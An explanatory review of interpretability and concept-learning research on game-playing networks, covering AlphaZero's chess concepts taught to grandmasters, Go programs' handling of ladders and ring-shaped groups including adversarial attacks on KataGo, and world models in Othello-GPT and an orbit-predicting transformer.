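In AlphaZero's main line, a black pawn advances to h6 and attacks the bishop, which retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had wanted. The pawn on h6 weakens the cover around Black's king, which justifies White's seemingly wasted move. Black castles, and an exchange on d4 brings White's queen to that square. Black's knight then moves to g4, opening a bishop's line of attack on the queen. On move 13, White takes the knight and lets the queen be captured, giving up a piece conventionally worth 9 points for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. White stands better after this trade, but would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

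Another puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. AlphaZero plays 21.Qd2, a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice the b-pawn five moves later, although White's king is on b1, behind that pawn. The grandmaster, who had missed both moves, called the later pawn advance "not natural". The player's score on this concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4. Schut and colleagues describe the shared idea as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term and preventive goals, but concede that it isn't clear exactly what the positions have in common.

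Learning sometimes failed. Even for this concept, the player missed two of the four new puzzles, and scores fell on two other concepts. Schut and colleagues also quote a comment, made after AlphaZero's solution was revealed, that one idea was "hard to spot". A pupil who sees a few such examples without any explanation has to guess which of their many features matter.

### What the players may have learned instead

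The study had no control group, although the researchers did use a control when they taught networks. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaZero's solutions may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. They think this is less of a risk with top players, who look for such moves all the time. But the players had just seen a dozen or more examples of the counterintuitive moves AlphaZero chooses, and they were scored on agreement with its choices. Kramnik had also studied AlphaZero's games closely as a co-author of the earlier work by McGrath and colleagues.

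The researchers could have improved the design by also testing each player on some of the other players' concepts, since each player studied different ones. If scores rose just as much on concepts they hadn't studied, the players would have learned AlphaZero's general style of play rather than particular ideas.

Outside chess, *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) did include a comparison group. People learned a task from earlier players over several generations, and some populations included machine players in the first generation. The people who learned directly from machines earned about 405 points more than their counterparts in human-only populations, and three generations later the lead was still about 229 points. So people can learn from a machine and pass on what they learned, which makes the grandmasters' improvement more plausible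 but doesn't show what the grandmasters learned.

The choice of concepts also limits the result. The grandmasters saw only concepts that a weaker network had already learned from examples, and the method searches only for concepts that lie along a sparse direction in activation space. Even if all 13 had been easy to learn, we would still know little about how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire.

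### New concepts or new judgement?

The Lichess post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* raises a more basic objection, arguing that humans often know the relevant idea and see it in the position, but reject the move because they miss something several moves later. Provoking a pawn move with a bishop is a familiar idea, as Schut and colleagues accept. 9.Bg5 is so strong in AlphaZero's line because of the queen sacrifice on move 13, which a player has to calculate and then assess correctly. The post therefore suggests that the grandmasters may have lacked AlphaZero's ability to calculate rather than its concepts.

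This objection is strong for individual puzzles, but it doesn't explain why scores rose, since nobody's calculation improves much from studying a dozen positions. The players may have learned which lines are worth calculating. A strong player can't examine every move and has to decide early which ones look promising. If AlphaZero's examples changed those decisions, the players learned something useful, whether or not it counts as a concept.

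The researchers' analysis also suggests that AlphaZero uses familiar ideas but gives them different weight than people do. They built graphs that connect AlphaZero's concept vectors with vectors for human concepts, based on how strongly the concepts are related and how often they occur together. The concept behind 9.Bg5 and 21.Qd2 is linked to White's space and to recapturing pieces. Graphs in the preprint also include rook activity and king safety. Schut and colleagues speculate that people have fixed expectations about which concepts matter in a position, whereas AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. In one position, most players would capture on h5 with a rook to continue their attack on the king, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to c1 and starts regrouping on the other side.

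The graphs can't settle the question because every reference point in them is a human concept. Even a completely new idea would appear there as a mixture of old ones. Schut and colleagues similarly point out that any description of a new concept has to use existing words. A mixture can also become a concept in its own right. A knight outpost combines a square, a piece and the absence of enemy pawns that could attack it, yet players recognise one at a glance. It would be more informative to rebuild AlphaZero's vectors from those of known human concepts, rather than from human games, and see how much is left over.

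Schut and colleagues count new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as superhuman knowledge, so their main claim doesn't depend on finding ideas with no human counterpart. The evidence for such ideas is considerably weaker than the evidence for new ways of combining and weighing known ones.

### Attempts to extend the work

Outsiders can't repeat the study exactly, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary and the players' individual answers are private. A close substitute should be possible, because *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* repeated the earlier AlphaZero probing work using open-source chess networks and got similar results. But nobody seems to have published a repeat of the grandmaster test. Lomasov and colleagues point out that the study used only standard chess, so it is unclear whether its concepts would carry over to a variant such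 as Chess960.

In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) applied the same contrast between better and worse lines to Leela Chess Zero. His sparse autoencoder has one group of features for what the two lines share and another for what differs. On new examples, a probe that used all the features could barely tell the better lines from the worse ones. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.58, where guessing on balanced data would give about 0.5. The features he picked out for illustration resemble ordinary chess ideas, such as the safety of pieces and threats by a rook. The probe's weak result suggests that good plans share no simple distinguishing property. This is compatible with the work of Schut and colleagues, who looked for many specific vectors rather than one general difference.

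*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) also contrasts better and worse play, but without using a network's activations. In its method, BinProp, a language model proposes rules about chess positions as short programs. BinProp keeps the rules that hold more often in winning positions than in losing ones, then selects those that best separate positions after Stockfish's preferred move from positions after a weaker one. A rule's score is its lowest accuracy across three groups of unseen positions, including some that closely resemble the good ones but have lost the advantage. The best language model averaged 0.296 with BinProp and 0.031 when just asked for an explanation.

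These scores are low, since a rule that answered at random would average about 0.35. Fifteen titled players preferred BinProp's explanations 59.9% of the time, with a 95% interval of 48.5% to 70.9%, so even that preference is uncertain. The method also provides no direct evidence of what Stockfish represents. But some of its rules show that an idea can be easy to understand even if it has no name. One compares the percentage of each side's available moves that would put the moved piece in danger, and it holds when the opponent's figure is at least 12 percentage points higher than the player's. Chess players have no standard term for this, though most would see at once why it is an advantage.

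## Go programs and the ideas they found, delayed or missed

Programs that taught themselves Go rediscovered much of what professionals know. But they were surprisingly slow to learn a tactic that beginners are taught in their first lessons, and they misjudged a kind of position that amateurs can read correctly. These failures are good evidence about missing concepts, which are hard to establish from probes alone.

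Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an enemy group by filling its last liberty. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe, because the opponent can never fill both.

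### Corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero found and then replaced

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, introduced in 2017, learned Go much as AlphaZero later learned chess. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had started from human games and used a few hand-engineered inputs, as Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero*. AlphaGo Zero received only the stones on the board and the recent moves. It played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

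In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues searched AlphaGo Zero's training games for joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals play. They found five well-known ones and recorded when each first appeared. They also tracked which corner sequence the program played most often. After 10 hours of training, it most often played a weak move. After 47 hours, it most often invaded at the point on the third line from both edges of the corner, which is also common in professional play. Later it preferred a variation of this invasion that people had not known.

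The first appearance of a joseki is weak evidence, since a short sequence can turn up by accident somewhere in millions of games. How often the program chose the sequence is more informative, though the program could play a joseki without sharing a professional's reasons for it. AlphaGo Zero first reached a standard human sequence and later departed from it, as we would expect if joseki are good solutions that people had not finished improving.

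Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture to predict the moves of strong human players. This network predicted professionals' moves and the results of their games more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but it was the weaker player, and AlphaGo Zero overtook it within the first 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play.

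The comparison only partly supports this. A network that imitates people also learns their habits and mistakes, so it would predict their moves better than AlphaGo Zero even if both networks had the same concepts and AlphaGo Zero simply judged positions more accurately. The experiment does show that a network can play better than another while predicting human moves less well.

### Why ladders came late

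A ladder is a way of chasing a group that has one liberty left. The defender extends the group to get a second liberty, the attacker fills one of the two, and the exchange repeats one step further along a diagonal. The chase normally ends in capture at the edge of the board, but it fails if one of the defender's stones lies in its path. A single stone in the far corner can therefore decide whether starting a ladder is a very good move or a very bad one.

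Ladders are among the first things people learn about Go, but AlphaGo Zero learned them much later than most other ideas. By 19 hours of training, its games already showed the fundamentals of territory, influence and keeping groups alive.

The usual explanation for the delay is that AlphaGo Zero's network is convolutional, so each layer calculates new values for a point from only that point and its immediate neighbours. Information travels one point per layer, so a stone 15 points away can affect a ladder only after at least 15 layers. AlphaGo Zero had 20 blocks with two such layers each, enough to cross the whole board. The network could represent a ladder in principle, but training had to make every step of a long relay work, with little benefit from a partial relay, whereas a beginner can trace the ladder's diagonal with a finger.

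*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Wu added several inputs by hand instead of relying on training to discover the same information. They mark stones with one, two or three liberties, stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, and moves that would catch the opponent in a ladder. He also added global pooling, which summarises the whole board at certain layers and feeds the summary back to every point.

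Wu tested both additions in training runs of about two days. Without the game-specific inputs and two minor rules about passing, KataGo was 161 Elo points weaker at the end of training and took about 1.55 times as long to reach a given strength. Without global pooling, it was 176 points weaker and took 1.6 times as long. These results fit the locality account, but Wu removed all the game-specific inputs together, so we can't tell from them how much the ladder inputs contributed. KataGo's skill with ladders is also poor evidence of convergence, because a person supplied part of the concept.

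In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues compared two networks trained on the same million games between strong human players. One had ten convolutional blocks. The other had seven convolutional blocks and three transformer blocks, which let every point on the board draw directly on every other point. The convolutional network recognised ladders with 59% accuracy and the mixed network with 80%. The locality of convolution therefore seems to be an obstacle to recognising ladders, though 80% is still unimpressive for such an elementary tactic.

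### Groups that form a ring

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An early version won through a technicality about when a game ends. After the researchers blocked that trick, the adversary found a more interesting way to win, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training.

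The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a smaller group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could often have saved the ring, but for most of the game it typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and sometimes this estimate falls sharply only one move before the capture.

The adversary won all 1,000 games against KataGo playing without search. It won 97% when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move (a visit is roughly one position examined by the search), which makes KataGo much stronger than any person. At ten million visits, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. But it loses to amateurs because it plays badly apart from this one trick.

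People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, whom *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) describes as an amateur, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. He also beat Leela Zero, another strong program. The weakness is therefore general enough for a person to understand and exploit in different games.

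### A faulty way of counting

Wu proposed an explanation in the discussion under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. A convolutional network could count a group's liberties by passing totals from stone to stone. At each stone, it would add that stone's liberties to the total from the eastern neighbour and pass the result west, and it would do the same in the other directions. This method would work on any group whose branches come to an end, but not on a ring, which has no end.

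Suppose a ring of 20 stones has 6 liberties. A total that moves one stone per layer gets back to its starting point after 20 layers, having counted all 6. Nothing marks these liberties as already counted, so after 40 layers the total is 12. The network would then treat a group in mortal danger as comfortably safe. (KataGo's hand-made inputs don't solve the problem, because they only mark stones with up to three liberties.)

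On this account, KataGo learned something very close to the human concept. A person treats a group's liberties as a set of points, so counting one twice is a mistake, whereas the network would keep a running total that can include the same point twice. The two methods agree on nearly every position in ordinary play. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise in fewer than 0.1% of games. If the rate in self-play is similar, fewer than 4,200 of the 4.2 million games in KataGo's original training run contained one. Ladders are far more common, which may be why programs learned them, though late, but did not learn rings.

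Wu's best evidence is that the misjudgement consistently went away when he edited positions to break the ring but leave the inner group surrounded. He was more than 70% confident that the combination of convolution and scarce data was the main reason for the failure, but he had not identified the counting procedure inside the network. In a forum thread titled *Ars Technica article about go*, he added that ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero had also struggled with such groups when he tested them a couple of years earlier. The networks seem to have learned the same slightly wrong idea.

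Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differ by a single stone, which breaks the ring. The activations are fairly similar up to layer 25. At layer 26 they differ strongly, but only in a few channels, which are sets of activations that apply the same calculation at every point of the board. The researchers then gave the ring position to a later KataGo network that had been trained on rings. Its activations differed from the original network's in much the same channels, and in a similar way. This training seems to have made the network treat a ring more like a broken ring.

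This narrows down where to look, but it doesn't confirm Wu's account. If the network evaluates one position correctly and the other wrongly, its activations have to diverge somewhere, and layer 26 may just be where the evaluation first becomes visible. Wang and colleagues did not test whether changing these channels would change the forecast.

### Attempts to fix it

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved networks, and it began winning again with a slightly different ring.

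In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own. In the second, a network and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which has no built-in preference for nearby points, and trained it entirely on its own games. If convolution caused the vulnerability, the transformer should have been safe.

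| Program | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Network after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

(The figure of 27% comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the same work. Each defended program faced an attacker that had trained against it or a close relative, for different lengths of time, so small differences between rows mean little.)

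The vision transformer's failure is the most informative result because it shows that the weakness does not require a convolutional network. The transformer was about as strong as the best human players, though *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes it as just short of superhuman. It lost 2.5% of games even to the original adversary, which had never encountered it. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the more likely cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to correct a misunderstanding they share. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the weakness.

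This test does not rule out Wu's other factor, the scarcity of rings. In a comment under *Beyond the Board*, he pointed out that rings vary in size, in the number of eyes and liberties, and in the state of the groups inside and outside them. A program that learns a few of these combinations doesn't seem to generalise to the rest. Tseng and colleagues likewise found that differences between rings, which greatly affect the networks, make little difference to a human defender. People don't need special training on rings because they apply the same idea of liberties there as everywhere else.

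In one attack found in 2024, which involves no ring, KataGo gives away two stones expecting to recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits. The network receives the rule as an input, but Wu found that its outputs in these positions did not change when he switched between versions of the rule. The rule almost never affects the result of a game, so training did little to make the network use it. The Hex agent's trouble with dead cells may have a similar cause.

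Tseng and colleagues write that these programs fail to represent cyclic shapes, but their experiments show only that the programs do not reliably act on the safety of such groups. A network could represent a ring and still fail to use that information when judging whether the group will survive. Nobody seems to have published a probe that would distinguish these possibilities. The distinction would matter to someone trying to repair the network, though hardly to an opponent.

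More recent work has reduced the problem without clearly solving it. In the 2025 experiment by Ju and colleagues, the attack worked against the mixed network 24% of the time, compared with 70% for the convolutional one. But that test reused 24 games from Wang and colleagues, and the earlier defences also did well against old attacks before failing against new ones. KataGo has since adopted a transformer design. The analysis service AI Sensei, in *Transformers are here*, reports significantly stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but doesn't mention rings. No one appears to have published an attempt to train a new adversary against these networks, so whether the weakness remains is unknown, and the earlier vision transformer's record is a reason not to assume that the change of architecture fixed it.

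### Looking for the vocabulary of commentators

The studies of rings start from the programs' mistakes, but *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) starts from the words people use. The researchers collected about 9,500 full-size games in which volunteers had commented on individual moves for weaker players, and chose the 30 most common Go terms in the 458,182 comments. They then fitted linear probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position would contain each term.

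They did this for two networks. One had learned to imitate human moves and played at the level of a decent amateur. The other, ELF OpenGo, had learned from self-play. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, which give the probability that a probe ranks a random position whose comment contains the term higher than a random one whose comment doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation | Self-play |
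|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | An attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | A standard local sequence | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko | A repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | A threat to capture next move | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | A surrounded empty point | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut | A move that keeps two groups apart | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Across all the words tested, the two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97. Part of this agreement must come from the comments themselves, so it does not by itself show that the two networks, only one of which had learned from people, converged on the same human vocabulary. Some words, such as "fuseki" (the opening), are easy to predict from any good description of the board because commentators use them at predictable moments. The probes predict what people choose to mention, which is only loosely related to what is on the board. Atari and eye,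 for example, score lower than joseki even though they are far more basic, probably because commentators rarely point them out.

Tomlin and colleagues included controls, which showed that Go terms were easier to predict than ordinary words, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained one. There were exceptions, such as the word "opponents", which scored 0.85 and 0.89, presumably because it accompanies certain game situations. They also wrote rules to detect cuts, eyes, ladders and walls. Probes for these patterns averaged 0.96 in the imitation network and 0.98 in ELF OpenGo. They scored highest in early layers, whereas the commentators' terms were easiest to predict from later ones.

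ELF OpenGo is also one of the programs that misjudge rings. So a probe for eyes can do very well on ordinary games even if the network misjudges which groups are safe in rare positions. The probe's score can't reveal this fault if the test positions contain hardly any rings.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, looked for ideas without starting from a vocabulary. They removed stones from a position and recorded how KataGo's forecast changed. For two stones, the interaction is

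$$I(\{a,b\}) = v(a,b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\varnothing)$$

where v is White's estimated advantage (the logarithm of the odds that White wins) with only the listed stones present, while the rest of the board stays the same. If the advantage is 1.0 with both stones, 0.3 with only a, 0.2 with only b and 0 with neither, the interaction is 0.5. This is the part of the advantage that depends on having the two stones together. Larger sets of stones have similar formulas, and the researchers added a version for cases where any one of several stones is enough.

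Zhou and colleagues analysed ten stones at a time, since the number of possible sets doubles with every stone. Between 80% and 85% of the interactions were negligible. Professional players compared the important combinations with their own understanding of the shapes. Many matched that understanding, but a few conflicted with it. The conflicting combinations are candidates for machine-specific concepts. However, some surprising combinations could be products of the method, because removing stones creates positions that would not arise in a game. The researchers also had to correct for biased forecasts when one side had far more stones. Unlike the chess study with grandmasters, this one did not test whether players improved after learning the combinations.

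### What professionals took from the programs

Professionals have, however, studied with Go programs for years, and their tournament games show how their play changed. Shin and colleagues reported in 2023 that professionals' moves became better and more novel after superhuman programs appeared. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies with similar findings. It also cites evidence that players converged on fewer patterns, and that professional openings changed fastest shortly after AlphaGo and then settled. The novelty and the convergence are compatible, because a move can be new compared with the past even if everyone soon plays it.

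Cerioli and colleagues examined professional games from 1980 to 2026 for changes in how strongly fights in different parts of the board depend on one another. They used KataGo to predict who would own each point at the end of the game, then added a stone at a random empty point and recorded which groups and contested areas changed together in the prediction. Repeating this gives a network in which links are stronger between areas that are close together or tend to change together. Their measure of tension is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of link strengths, which is high when many areas are strongly connected and a single move can affect several of them.

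Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then stayed above its old level. Since 2016 it has been close to Leela Zero's, which is only slightly higher around the middle of the game. Across skill levels, however, tension falls as players improve and the local skirmishes typical of beginners give way to more coordinated play across the whole board. The rise among professionals is therefore unlikely to reflect a general increase in skill of the familiar kind.

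The timing makes it less clear that AlphaGo taught professionals to play this way. Cerioli and colleagues point out that the rise after 2008 coincided with the first programs to use Monte Carlo tree search, such as Crazy Stone. But no program defeated a world champion until AlphaGo did in 2016, so professionals had much less reason to imitate the earlier ones. Some other change in professional Go may have started the trend, and AlphaGo may then have accelerated it. The study has no comparison group of professionals who never used the programs, and it can't separate these explanations.

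Professionals did not simply copy the most visible habits of Go programs. In games between various tournament programs, moves tend to be farther from the previous move and less often in contact with enemy stones than in human games. Since 2016, professionals' moves have instead become slightly closer to the previous move and more often in contact with enemy stones. If professionals did learn from the programs, they probably learned something about leaving several fights unresolved at once, which is closer to judgement than to a rule about where to play. They still find this difficult. In balanced positions, their error rate rises steadily through the late middle game as fights accumulate, while the tournament programs' error rate stays low.

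## Othello boards and planetary orbits in networks trained to predict the next step

The self-play chess and Go programs received the board as input, and training rewarded them for winning. Researchers have also studied networks that receive only a sequence, such as a list of moves or a planet's past positions, and learn only to continue it. The training data include no board or force. If a network learns to represent one anyway, it has recovered something people use to explain the sequence. Researchers often call such a representation a world model.

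### A board inferred from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times during a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns which square.

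In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. Each playable square was an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that B4 and C4 are neighbours. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and another from about 140,000 championship games. The move rated most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time for the random-game version and 5.17% for the championship version, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues also trained a version on random games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network can't have simply memorised games.

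Li and colleagues then fitted linear probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The error rate never fell below 20%, only slightly better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. Probes with one additional layer, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, reduced it to 1.7%. On an untrained network, these probes still had an error rate of about 25%, so their accuracy depended on what the network had learned in training. The researchers concluded that the network represents the board in a nonlinear form.

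To test whether the network uses this representation, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could reach. The second result is particularly good evidence because the network can't have learned what to play on such boards from examples.

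### Black and white, or mine and theirs

If we swap the colours of all the discs on an Othello board and also swap whose turn it is, the legal moves stay the same. A network that predicts legal moves therefore needs to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, but not black from white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the current player's point of view. Linear probes for these labels reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with only 75% for black, white and empty.

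It may seem odd that such a small change of labels matters so much, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can easily translate between them:

| Player to move | Owner of the disc | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | Black |
| Black | Opponent | White |
| White | Player to move | White |
| White | Opponent | Black |

But a linear probe can't do this translation. Suppose the network has one activation, m, that is +1 for the mover's own disc and −1 for an opponent's, and another, t, that is +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The probe computes am + bt + k, where a positive result should mean black. The first and last rows require a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0, and adding these shows that k must be positive. The middle rows require −a + b + k < 0 and a − b + k < 0, so k must also be negative, and no choice of weights works. A probe with an extra layer can combine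 the two activations nonlinearly, which is why the stronger probes of Li and colleagues succeeded.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, shows that the original linear score meant little. He calculated that predicting the board only from who placed each disc, ignoring all flips, gives 80% accuracy. This is higher than the 74% he reports for a linear probe that classifies squares as black, white or empty. When the labels are "mine" and "theirs" instead, ignoring flips gives 81% but the linear probe reaches 99%, so the network must have represented the effects of the flips.

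The new labels also made interventions much simpler. To change the owner of a disc, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations at every layer. This cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as good as the earlier method. To erase a disc, they added the direction for "empty", which cut the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

A concept can therefore look absent, or strangely encoded, because researchers tested for it in the wrong terms. Nanda and colleagues describe this as a danger of projecting preconceptions onto a network. The first probes tested for a human concept, but the task required a different one. That concept isn't alien either, since Othello players looking for a move also think about their own discs and their opponent's. Nanda and colleagues concede that the network's labels are perfectly sensible in hindsight.

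The low probe scores that Lomasov and colleagues found in the later layers of a chess network might likewise rise if someone described the same facts from another point of view. But Othello was an easy case, because stronger probes had already shown that the information was there and the better labels were familiar. If a network used a distinction that nobody had thought of, researchers would have no obvious alternative labels to try.

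The finding has held up well. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, and all of them learned the layout of the board and had very similar board features. In *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), single transformers learned two games at once. One variant of Othello flips only the two outermost trapped discs, and another removes trapped discs from the board. Directions from a probe for ordinary Othello could edit the model's representation of the board in these variants nearly as well as directions from the variant's own probe. Chawla and colleagues also shuffled the names of the squares. The directions for the two naming schemes then looked unrelated, but after a rotation their similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. So the board representation doesn't depend much on the exact rules or on how the moves are written.

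### Many small rules instead of one procedure

To work out the current position from a list of moves, a person would replay the game, flipping discs after each move. Othello-GPT can't do this because a game can have 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. It also can't build on the board it computed for the previous move, since that board is ready only in a late layer and early layers can't take input from later ones.

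Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found evidence that the network instead combines many rules about small parts of the board. One rule applies when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty. It shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to the player who just moved. The shift is often right, but the rule also applies when B4 or C4 already belonged to that player, in which case the move may have flipped nothing. Later layers then have to override the rule, so the network takes longer to represent these squares correctly.

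The network also seems to find legal moves by using many separate neurons to detect the lines of discs that make them legal. There are 1,036 such lines, between 15 and 18 for each square. In layers 4 to 6, about 75% of these lines have a neuron that detects them almost perfectly, usually along with other lines that make the same move legal. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made. The move count helps predict which moves are legal because corners are never legal in the first few moves and are more likely to be legal later.

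Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules automatically by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. The trees predicted activation well (r² above 0.7) for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. The researchers then switched off the neurons that detect one line. When that line made a move legal, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when a different line made it legal. These figures exclude the central squares, where the effects were less specific. So the neurons do roughly what their rules predict, but in most cases something else in the network still supports the move. Singh and colleagues cite Maar's *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*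 (2025) for one candidate, a mechanism that carries changes of ownership from move to move and doesn't fit rules of this kind.

The many small rules are compatible with a world model, although some readers took them as evidence against one, because the network uses the rules to calculate the board. The interventions show that it then uses the result. The network reaches the same concept as a person by a quite different method, though the difference may be smaller than it looks. One commenter on the post by Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues points out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of local checks. If a network has to perform the checks in parallel, they may look like unrelated rules even if a short description would generate all of them.

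The network doesn't always need the whole board, though. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board, and the probes become less accurate. They suggest that simpler cues may be enough when few squares are empty. Editing the board late in the game still changes the predictions as expected, so the network probably uses both the board and simpler cues. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% at move 58. The very low error rate that Li and colleagues reported counts only the top prediction, so the two results are compatible.

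Training data also matters. Cao and colleagues report that Vafa and colleagues earlier tested the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. It sometimes predicted a move after one opening but not after another opening that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The version trained on random games did not have these problems. Its training games were more varied, but there were also far more of them, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

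### What the network treats as alike

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) proposed testing how a network learns something new, rather than looking at its activations. Someone who understands Othello knows that two games which reach the same board are equivalent from then on. If she were told the value of some new property of the board after one game, she would expect the same value after the other.

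For Othello, Vafa and colleagues randomly assigned a 0 or a 1 to each board. They fine-tuned the network (trained it a little further) on 100 sequences of moves, each labelled with the number for the resulting board, and then looked at its predictions for other sequences. They repeated this process with 100 different random assignments. If the network learns in terms of boards, its predictions should agree for sequences that reach the same board and often differ for sequences that reach different ones. The researchers scored both properties from 0, for an uninformative network, to 1.

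A transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves therefore does not seem to have made the board a better basis for learning new tasks. The trained transformer was more likely to confuse two boards if they had the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned another type of network, called Mamba, to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves. This makes sense, since its original training never penalised it for confusing such boards. The Hex agent had similar trouble with dead cells.

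These results are compatible with the interventions, which show that the network uses the board to choose moves. The activations also contain a record of the moves themselves, and fine-tuning on 100 examples can easily pick up on that instead of the board. To pass the new test, the network must rely on the board by default when it learns something else, which is a much stricter requirement.

### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

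Vafa and colleagues applied the same test to planetary motion. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His description predicted the planets' positions very well but didn't explain why they move that way. Isaac Newton later derived Kepler's ellipses from a law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to many things besides orbits.

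The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its input was a sequence of positions, with each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 values. It predicted the next position in new solar systems with an r² above 0.9999.

According to Newton, an orbit's future depends only on the bodies' masses and their current relative positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues therefore created 100 small tasks whose outputs were weighted sums of these quantities, and fine-tuned the network separately on each. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state. It had learned to predict positions very accurately, but had not organised what it learned around Newton's quantities.

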